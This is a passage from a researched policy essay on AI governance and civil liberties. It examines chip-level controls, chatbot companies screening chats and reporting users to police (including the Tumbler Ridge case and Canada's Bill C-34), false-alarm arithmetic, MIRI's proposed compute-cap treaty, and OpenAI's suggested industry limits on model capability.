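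Designers can build in some protections that no update can change. Petrie would build the keys that check licences into the chip's circuits, so a later government could not add itself as a signatory. But nobody could remove a corrupt signatory from those chips either. Similarly, any loophole in a permanent baseline of permitted uses would also be permanent.

If the firmware is open source, owners could see what a new version does, but refusing the update would mean losing the use of their chips within months. Even hardwired protections last only as long as the chips, which data centres replace every few years. A government could require a different design in the next generation.

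Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They argue that if states come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, they will impose some form of oversight anyway, and that FlexHEG could make that oversight more private. That may be true of a race between governments that don't trust each other. But a government that only wants to enforce a limit on large training runs could use a much simpler device, such as a sealed counter with no connection to the user's data. No firmware update could make that counter read a customer's files. Its measurement would be cruder, because the government could not tell how much of the total went into any one model.

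## Monitoring what users type and reporting them to police

A chatbot company has access to far more information than a sealed counter on a chip would record, because its software has to process every message to answer it. Companies that run closed models therefore need no new hardware or law to monitor what users type. OpenAI and Anthropic already screen conversations, and both have reported users to the police.

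### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company handles violence on ChatGPT:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless", and hash-matching, which looks for known illegal files.
2. When the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained employee reads the messages in context and looks for patterns over time.
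3. The employee dismisses the flag, passes it on for closer review or finds a breach of the rules. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones.
4. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation. If the investigators find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

ChatGPT can also refuse a request without any employee seeing it. Software monitors every user, and employees read only the conversations it flags. A user can appeal a ban, but OpenAI doesn't describe a way to contest a report to the police. It also doesn't say how long it keeps flagged conversations. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

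Some warning signs emerge only over several conversations, so OpenAI has developed "safety summaries", notes that help ChatGPT take earlier signs into account. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries improved the safety of ChatGPT's responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That is probably accurate enough to make a chatbot more careful, but not to accuse someone of planning a crime, so anyone deciding whether to call the police should read the original messages.

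Few figures are public. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that there was no earlier figure to compare it with. At that rate, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, or one for every 1.25 million users if ChatGPT has a billion users.

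OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To be useful to civil libertarians, the report should include how many conversations employees read, how many bans OpenAI issued, and how many referrals the police found baseless.

Even less is known about Anthropic. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two voluntary reports to police within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. In one case, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. It is reasonable for a company to act on such a threat, but a written standard matters more when the company judging the threat is also its target.

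### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's new threshold

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Many users had not realised that employees might read their chats, and Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, described an angry public reaction.

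This policy later came under pressure because of a decision OpenAI had made two months earlier. In June 2025 its software flagged an account with messages about gun violence. Employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, decided against it and banned the account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life. The casualty figures come from the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

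Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on February 24. Two days later Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to him that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, but that the company would now refer the same account to the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible over the previous few months, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and time.

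O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users had missed it, and the company found it only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI promised to improve that system and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Improving the system would reduce users' privacy, because it is easiest to recognise banned people who return under another name if every user has to prove who they are.

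No one can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received it eight months beforehand, and it would have concerned messages that reviewers did not consider a plan. The police might have visited and found nothing they could act on, or they might have found enough to intervene.

In one Florida case, reporting a user to the police worked more or less as intended. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI. In May federal agents passed two months of messages to the local sheriff, whose officers found that he had also been harassing the woman directly. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese outlet's summary of a USA Today report.

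The officers had evidence beyond the chat because the woman had saved the man's threats to her. That evidence matters because people say untrue things to chatbots. The man claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The file that reached the sheriff also left out ChatGPT's replies. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the chatbot calmed the user, encouraged him or treated the conversation as fiction.

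OpenAI has continued to tighten its rules. By April 2026, its wording on reports to police had changed from "may refer" to "we notify". In October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause the accounts of people who have several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is available elsewhere. This limit applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so it will also affect historians and crime reporters.

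All this happened in 14 months without a new law, although Canadian ministers had threatened one. Civil libertarians who expect monitoring to expand after a tragedy can cite this case as an example, but OpenAI had begun to revise its referral criteria before the shooting.

### What Bill C-34 would require

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers large AI chatbots. The bill would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, what information it should send and how. The guidelines would deal with content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. The bill does not order companies to report dangerous users.

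As worded, the bill requires only a reasonable suspicion that a risk exists, which is a lower bar than OpenAI's requirement that the risk be both imminent and credible. The Commission could set a higher bar in the guidelines, and it must take privacy and freedom of expression into account when it writes them. But a company that ignored the guidelines would apparently not breach its duty to "act responsibly", because the bill defines that duty by a list of other sections.

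One of those other sections could make the advice compulsory. It requires companies to take whatever measures the regulations prescribe when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. Regulators could use it to require reports to the police without a new vote in Parliament. The requirement could even cover suicidal users, whom OpenAI chose not to report in its 2025 policy. Parliament could prevent this by adding a sentence that limits the measures to helping the user.

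The bill doesn't require companies to search their services proactively for harmful content. But when a user expresses one of those intentions, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A chatbot can do that only if software checks every message for such intentions. This is a mild form of monitoring, because the software doesn't have to keep a record or tell anyone.

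The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not messages to a chatbot. Its duties would therefore apply if a man told ChatGPT that he wanted to hurt someone, but not if he told a friend in a private message. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned in March that extending online-harms law to chatbots would remove privacy safeguards that the government had added after critics said an earlier proposal encouraged surveillance.

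The bill would at least make reporting more visible. Each company would have to publish a safety plan stating its criteria for contacting the police, if it has any, and the number of times it did so. The plan could not contain personal information, and the public version would leave out the circumstances of each report.

None of this is law yet. As of December 5, 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments succeed. Most of the argument has been about a separate part of the bill, which would ban social media accounts for children under 16.

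Even if the bill passed quickly, its rules would not take effect soon. In June, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected the changes to be several years away. The Commission does not exist yet, and Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition MP who said the government's own estimate for getting it working was 12 to 18 months or more. In testimony on December 1, reproduced in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, including 31 left to the Commission.

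### The argument over a duty to report

When ministers threatened a stricter law in February, Geist objected that companies would watch their users more closely if they had to report them. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, adds that a low threshold for reporting could expose innocent people to police investigations or worse. He also sees no natural limit to such a rule, which would presumably spread from chatbots to almost everything people write, because emails, text messages and documents stored online pass through companies too. He told BetaKit that few people would want Google to monitor their emails and report on them.

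Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that the police could use the information. He told BetaKit that a vast amount of material on ChatGPT might suggest some kind of harm, including messages from people with mental health problems, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it. He also warned that policies written in response to a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one.

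Solomon answered that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake." David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Supporters of a duty to report can fairly say that OpenAI was already reading the messages, so the loss of privacy had happened before anyone discussed a report. Employees of a foreign company then made a judgement about public safety in private, using criteria that Canadians had never seen. A legal duty would at least let voters and courts examine the standard.

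They can also cite therapists, who in California and many other places have a legal duty to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, whereas an AI company has to pick a few dangerous people out of hundreds of millions it has never met.

Reporting of child sexual abuse material is a closer precedent. American law requires online companies to report such material when they find it, but not to search for it, so a duty to report need not include a duty to search. Canada has its own reporting law. OpenAI sends its reports, which may identify the user, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. But abuse images are illegal in themselves, and software can recognise known ones with few mistakes, whereas a violent sentence in a chat may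 be a plan, a fantasy or a line from a novel.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Geist thinks it is reasonable for companies to escalate serious cases. He wants them to publish their policies and yearly totals, and Bill C-34 covers much of this. He would also accept a uniform legal standard if the companies' own thresholds proved too strict. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy favours bringing chatbots under online-harms law but also discusses the limits of relying on law enforcement.

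A binding rule would still need to penalize careless reports as well as failures to report. A company that misses a warning may face grieving families, lawsuits and a summons from a minister. It is less likely to face consequences for a mistaken report, because the person the police question may never learn where the tip came from. Unless the law corrects this imbalance, a sensible company will report too many people.

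### A million false alarms

When real plotters are rare, a company that reports everyone its screen flags will report mostly innocent people, even if the screen is very accurate. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and one in a million, or 1,000 in all, is planning serious violence. Innocent users then outnumber plotters by about a million to one. A screen that catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

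Human review greatly improves the result. If employees spent 10 minutes on each flag, they would need about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 93 people, which a large company can afford. If they recognised 90% of the plotters and wrongly passed on 1% of the innocent, the police would receive 891 correct reports and about 10,000 mistaken ones. But employees would still have read the conversations of a million innocent people.

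It helps more to narrow the trigger, for example by flagging only messages that mention a target, a means and a time. Suppose this catches 60% of the plotters but flags only one innocent user in 100,000, and the reviewers are as good as before.

| | Broad screen | Narrow screen |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people whose chats employees read | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Plotters reported to police | 891 | 540 |
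| Innocent people reported to police | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of reports that are right | 8% | 84% |
| Plotters missed | 109 | 460 |

The narrow screen spares nearly all the innocent people but misses 351 more plotters. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it revised its referral criteria, and it moved some way towards the broad screen by no longer expecting a user to mention the target, means and timing. It now refers users at a rate of about 800 a year, still much closer to the narrow screen's 640 reports than to the broad screen's nearly 11,000. This suggests that its reviewers remain selective, though it doesn't show how often they are right.

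Catastrophic plots are presumably much rarer than murder plots, which makes the ratio of false reports to real ones worse. If only 10 of the billion users were trying to build a weapon that could kill millions, the broad screen and its reviewers would report nine of them, along with the same 10,000 innocent people. Many people would accept 10,000 needless police inquiries to stop nine such attacks. But the police would have to work out which nine of the 10,009 people reported were dangerous, and after a few thousand false alarms they might investigate less carefully.

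### Refusing, vetting and reporting

A company can respond to a dangerous request without reporting the user. It can refuse to answer, or pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with some requests to Fable 5. It can also keep a dangerous ability out of the public product and offer it only to organisations it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

| Response | What the company needs to know | What a mistake costs an innocent user |
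|---|---|---|
| Refuse, or use a weaker model | The request | A worse answer |
| Restrict the ability to vetted organisations | Who the customer is and what it does | No access to that ability |
| Report the person | Who the user is and what they wrote | A police inquiry, possibly an arrest |

Refusal is the only one of these that works without knowing who the user is. The software has to read the request but can delete it right away. Refusal also makes the million false alarms tolerable, because a million people would lose an answer instead of getting a visit from the police. Losing answers still harms people, especially those who do legitimate security work and run into filters like the one Anthropic added to Fable.

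A patient user can get around refusals by splitting a dangerous project into questions that look harmless, perhaps using several accounts. To catch this, a company has to keep users' histories and link their accounts, which means collecting much of the data that simple refusals don't require. For most dangerous abilities, it would be better to let some users get around refusals than to identify everyone, though that is harder to defend for help with a pathogen.

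Vetting collects more information about far fewer people than monitoring does. A hospital or software company that applies for access has to explain why it wants it, while the general public can stay anonymous. Independent researchers and small organisations without the right credentials lose out. Vetting raises the objection about centralised control more than the one about surveillance, because a company decides who may use the best tools.

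Reporting is most useful when the attacker doesn't need the model's help. The Tumbler Ridge shooter and the man in Florida did not need technical instructions, so a refusal would have achieved little. Someone designing a pathogen may need the model's help, in which case a refusal may stop or at least delay the attack. The case for reporting users is therefore stronger for ordinary violence than for most of the catastrophes AI safety proposals are meant to prevent.

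The known reports fit this pattern. They concern murder threats, a mass shooting and child sexual abuse, and none would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting such abuse. Some of OpenAI's 200 referrals may have involved weapons of mass destruction, but the company announced the figure alongside new limits on questions about violence and past attacks.

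Another major reason to screen conversations is to detect the risk of self-harm, which usually leads to the user being referred to a helpline instead of reported to the police. OpenAI may also alert a teenager's parents to signs of acute distress, without showing them the conversation. People in distress have good reason to want privacy. If they believe that confiding in a chatbot could bring the police, some will stop, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help.

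Companies would still scan chats for child abuse and threats of murder if governments gave up every rule against AI catastrophes, so civil libertarians who blame AI safety for the monitoring are mostly wrong. But the same software, reviewers and police contacts can easily serve other purposes. After the June 2026 export order, Anthropic promised the government that it would report malicious activity, a phrase that could cover much more than an imminent threat to someone's life.

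A company could refuse to answer dangerous technical questions, delete the records quickly, and involve the police only when a reviewer finds evidence that a particular person intends serious harm. A curious student who asks how nerve gas works would then get an incomplete answer, and the company would keep no lasting record of the question.

### Models that nobody can monitor

These responses all depend on the company running the model, so they don't work on someone who runs an open-weight model at home. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with modest skills can undo much of that training.

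Bill C-34's interruption rule and police guidelines also would not apply to a model running offline on a laptop. The bill defines a chatbot service as one that communicates over the internet and is available through a public website or application.

For the dissidents whom the Human Rights Foundation trains, the main attraction of local models is that companies can't read their chats. This is also useful to anyone who wants a private conversation about an illness or a divorce. Careful plotters will value it too, and more of them will move to local models as companies' reports to police get more publicity. Companies would then mostly catch the impulsive and the careless, while continuing to read the chats of innocent people.

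How much this matters again depends on the crime. If a man planning to shoot his former girlfriend switches to a local model, the police lose a warning they would not have had before chatbots existed. If a local model can give expert help with a pathogen, refusals and vetting by companies with closed models no longer keep that help from anyone. Monitoring closed models then helps only until open ones catch up. If that takes a year, governments have a year to tighten controls on DNA synthesis, improve vaccines and repair vulnerable software.

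A government that thinks this is too little time will be tempted to restrict the models themselves. In the July 2026 dispute over open weights, even the open letter published by Microsoft conceded that modified versions of open-weight models are hard to trace or reverse. This difficulty is a good reason to test the models more thoroughly before release, particularly for help with biological weapons.

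It is a much weaker reason to ban them, since a ban would push ordinary users back to companies that read their messages. A release rule limited to a few catastrophic abilities would avoid most of that harm, because a model that is poor at designing pathogens can still help a dissident plan a protest. The rule would not stop people from downloading a dangerous model that a developer in another country released. To prevent that, a government would have to block downloads and search private computers, or persuade the other country to adopt the same rule.

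## Global caps on computing power

If every country adopted the same rule, no government would need to block downloads from abroad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has written the most detailed draft of such a rule. Peter Thiel accuses MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, among other writers, of wanting a world government. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft argues that the rule is needed because catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

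*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty relies on compute caps, which are legal limits on the computation that may go into one model or on the number of chips that people may keep together without supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt the treaty and that its numbers are best guesses. But they drafted its articles in full, so readers can check whom each one would affect.

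### What the treaty would require

The treaty divides training runs into three bands:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must disclose all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing.
- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

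The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The lower limit matters more to small developers, because 10^22 operations cost about $52,000 under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions. A university group in Toronto could afford that much computing but would need the consent of two foreign governments.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, would have to keep them in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

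| Provision | Who is observed | What is recorded | Who can stop the activity | Must it widen? | Does it reach individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Developers using more than 10^22 operations | Code, data and copies of the model | American or Chinese inspectors | Yes, as algorithms improve | Some small developers |
| Chip registration | Owners of more than 16 H100s | Location, type and serial numbers | The technical body, which approves transfers | Yes, for the same reason | A few owners |
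| Production tracking | Chip factories and their buyers | Each AI chip's route to a data centre | The technical body | Perhaps, to consumer chips | Not directly |
| Checks on chip use | Data centres | Power use, network traffic and declared jobs | The technical body or the two governments | Yes, if running existing models becomes dangerous | Cloud customers, indirectly |
| Research limits | AI researchers | Interviews and employment | National agencies | Yes, to any new route to superintelligence | Yes, directly |
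| Action against outsiders | States outside the treaty | Satellite images and other intelligence | Member states, by force if necessary | It already covers every country | Everyone there who needs AI chips |

The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors could not take data out of a training facility, and the technical body would log access to sensitive files. These rules would offer some protection to, for example, medical records that a developer uses for training.

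A student who rents a single chip would also be affected, because the chip sits in a data centre with thousands of others. Inspectors could ask the operator what jobs its chips were running, then rerun some to check the answer. To rerun a chatbot's work, inspectors would need the users' prompts. Scher and colleagues want to keep sensitive user data away from inspectors, but they leave the methods to future work.

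They also warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research, inspectors must control how people use models as well as how companies train them, which would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously at that point, but Mythos 5's hacking abilities make that view harder to defend.

The research limits are the clearest case of monitoring individuals. Member states would have to prevent work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, lets people train models across scattered computers, or improves AI chips. They would have to stop people from teaching or publishing prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

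Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and perhaps tens of millions know the basics. They expect monitoring to focus mainly on the company staff, and they call their methods non-invasive. They also say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that states consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. Research on narrow uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

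A country outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips from members. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and members could still attack it afterwards if it broke the limits.

### How better algorithms lower the caps

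A fixed cap prevents less every year as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

original requirement × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

If the number of operations needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in about 53 months (8 × log₂(100)). A government that still wants to prevent systems with that ability must by then have lowered its threshold a hundredfold.

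Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the requirement falls threefold a year, which puts *d* at about 7.6 months. The requirement may now be falling faster. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The index also reflects gains from companies using more computation, so it doesn't measure *d* directly. If software efficiency also began improving 90% faster, *d* would now be about 4 months.

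The table applies both rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today. It is based on the treaty's assumption that an H100 performs about 990 trillion useful operations a second, and on a separate assumption that a home computer performs a tenth as many.

| Who could train the model | Operations available | If *d* is 7.6 months | If *d* is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer at the treaty's upper limit | 10^24 | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
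| A small company running 16 H100s for 90 days | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6.1 years | 3.2 years |
| One person running a home computer for 90 days | 7.7 × 10^20 | 10.7 years | 5.7 years |

The last row deserves some scepticism because it requires 17 halvings, a 130,000-fold improvement, and nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that much. A home computer might also lack the memory to train such a model. On the other hand, chips are getting faster, which the table doesn't account for.

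The limit on unregistered clusters has the same problem. If the computing requirement falls threefold a year, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s in August 2025 to about four by December 2026 and less than one by early 2028 to offer the same protection. Scher and colleagues built in some margin, so the limit might not need to fall that quickly, but they already mention eight H100s as a possible replacement.

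Enforcement would also become more intrusive. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a data centre with 10,000 chips. For clusters of 16 to 100, Scher and colleagues rely more on sting operations, black-market monitoring and payments to owners who hand over their chips. They expect registration of the smallest clusters covered to take two years, and they do not plan to register single chips at all. If single chips became dangerous, the police would be searching people's homes for them.

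Scher and colleagues do not deny any of this. They write that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them is "certainly not morally desirable". They disagree with civil libertarians about whether the trend can be stopped.

### Whether the drift can be stopped

Scher and colleagues' main answer is the research ban. If it lengthened *d* to 24 months, the home computer in the table would take 34 years to catch up instead of 10.7. But a single discovery could undo much of that delay. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of seven, roughly two years' progress at once. A small group could look for another such discovery with ordinary equipment, and Scher and colleagues concede that the ban would be hard to verify.

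The ban therefore protects the owners of small computers by restricting researchers. That might be a reasonable trade-off for someone who cares mainly about privacy at home, since there are far fewer researchers than computers, but it is a poor one for anyone who cares about free speech. The legal precedents don't help much either. One is the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone thinks of it. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on the doctrine, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish the secret of the hydrogen bomb.

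Scher and colleagues also cite the export controls that restricted encryption until 1996, an example more likely to alarm civil libertarians than to persuade them. A better precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed among themselves not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

Supporters can also say a cap may be temporary. A five-year halt would end before a home computer caught up at either rate in the table. But Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Their proposed treaty has no end date. The United States and China would both have to agree to relax the caps permanently, so either could keep them in force by refusing. The head of the technical body could tighten them for 30 days without anyone else's approval.

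Finally, governments could track chips from the factory. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new one to a registered data centre without visiting anyone's home. This would work best for chips made after the treaty began. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Hundreds of millions of people also own computers that inspectors could not recall.

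Ansari adds that the opportunity may not last, because chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated and the on-chip devices a treaty would need most are the least developed. If tracking did work, governments could extend it by limiting how well companies design consumer chips for AI training, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible research restriction. People would get slower graphics cards, but nobody would have to inspect them. That would be much better for privacy than registering the cards' owners.

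### The charge of world government

Thiel objects to the institutions such a treaty would create. Arc, an online magazine, quotes him as saying that "one world or not" is in a sense the same question as "antichrist or Armageddon". According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he predicts that the Antichrist will gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". He thinks parts of the system already exist, including tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions.

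Thiel takes catastrophe seriously. In an earlier interview with the Hoover Institution, he discussed fears of Armageddon alongside the dangers of a single world government. In a July 2026 essay, he and Sam Wolfe portrayed AI safety researchers as unwittingly building what a future tyrant will use. Apart from its theology, the argument resembles Bostrom's worry about "turnkey totalitarianism".

In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Thiel co-founded Palantir, a surveillance company that benefits from light regulation, but does not call him insincere. Lichtenberg's more important criticism is that Thiel's theory ends the debate, because if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss a particular rule in good faith. The theory gives no way to tell a treaty's good articles from its bad ones.

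The MIRI treaty would not create a world state. Its technical body would have no army or power to tax, and would depend on national governments for most of its intelligence. Members would enforce the rules through their own laws. Even the clause on military action forbids annexation and regime change.

The difference might seem small to someone in Brazil or Kenya, though. Washington and Beijing would set the limits, approve medium-sized training runs everywhere and decide whether to admit other countries to the governing council. Other members could recommend changes, but the council would not have to accept them. A researcher could ask officials to clarify what was illegal, but the treaty provides no court to challenge the answer in. O'Gara and colleagues, who also want ways to verify AI rules, imagined that democratic nations would agree on the rules, whereas this treaty gives a veto to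 the Chinese government, which imprisons dissidents.

Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the monitoring, but argue that the alternative is worse because one to ten people might end up with unrivalled power if a company builds a superintelligence it can control. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close and one company is likely to build it first. There is less reason to accept the treaty's concentrated power as the smaller danger if several companies are likely to keep pace with each other or the technology is likely to take much longer.

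### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Scher and colleagues model much of the treaty on nuclear agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Hardly anyone considers this monitoring a threat to civil liberties.

Nuclear material is easier to inspect than computing power. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, and a bomb will still need kilograms of fissile material in 2050. Dangerous AI systems have no such fixed minimum of computation. Inspectors of computing power would also have to find out what a chip is doing, which puts customers' privacy at risk.

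The number of sites might be manageable at first. No public register lists clusters as small as 16 H100s, but 100,000 chips split into groups of 50 would alone make 2,000 sites, nearly three times the IAEA's number. The treaty would reduce the total by moving small clusters into larger facilities, but it could not move home computers this way if the cap ever fell low enough to cover them.

Nuclear regulators already deal with private ownership. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. The nuclear comparison is therefore fairly good for the treaty's opening limits, which mostly affect companies. It becomes worse as those limits fall, because computers, unlike plutonium, are in nearly every home.

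Speed is another difference. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. The treaty gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site. Ansari recommends the IAEA's standard of making tampering visible rather than impossible, but that helps only if somebody sees the evidence in time. Large data centres would probably need constant monitoring by inspectors or cameras, as the treaty proposes.

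Nuclear inspection also did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which built weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or North Korea, which left it. Scher and colleagues say that even one such failure with superintelligence would be intolerable, which explains why their proposed treaty goes further than the nuclear one on research, withdrawal and the use of force. The IAEA's good record on civil liberties is therefore only limited evidence of how a much stricter system would affect them.

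### Limits that only the laboratories would accept

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested a cap that would bind only AI companies. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase.

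Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. Engineers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

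Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would not pass a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. They would monitor AI systems rather than the public, the only record would be a test score, and no official would gain the power to exclude anyone. This would protect privacy far better than the MIRI treaty. But OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, and neither of its essays names an outside body to check the results, so the public would have to trust the companies' reports.

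In a reply on December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's loss figures but pointed out that companies' scores are not comparable because each uses different code. Kaplan also warned that a cap on this first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers, and that this might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which would intrude on only a few companies.

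Better algorithms do not force the companies to lower a limit on capability, because a model that reaches the limit is covered whether its training took 10^26 operations or 10^22. However, perplexity is only a rough measure of capability, and the example of o1 suggests that models could still become more capable under a fixed limit on loss. The companies could respond by tightening the limit or adding other tests, and either change would affect them rather than their customers.

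Laboratories that agreed to a limit could not stop the computation needed to reach it from falling for everyone else. If a model at the limit takes 10^27 operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it will take 10^26 in about two years and 10^24 in a little over six. More outsiders could then build models the members had promised not to build, and some might publish the weights. The members could invite new companies to join, but they could not sign an agreement with every owner of 16 chips. An agreement between laboratories therefore only postpones the problem, unless the safeguards developed in the meantime also protect people from models built by those who never signed.

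## Whether modest oversight now prevents harsher surveillance later

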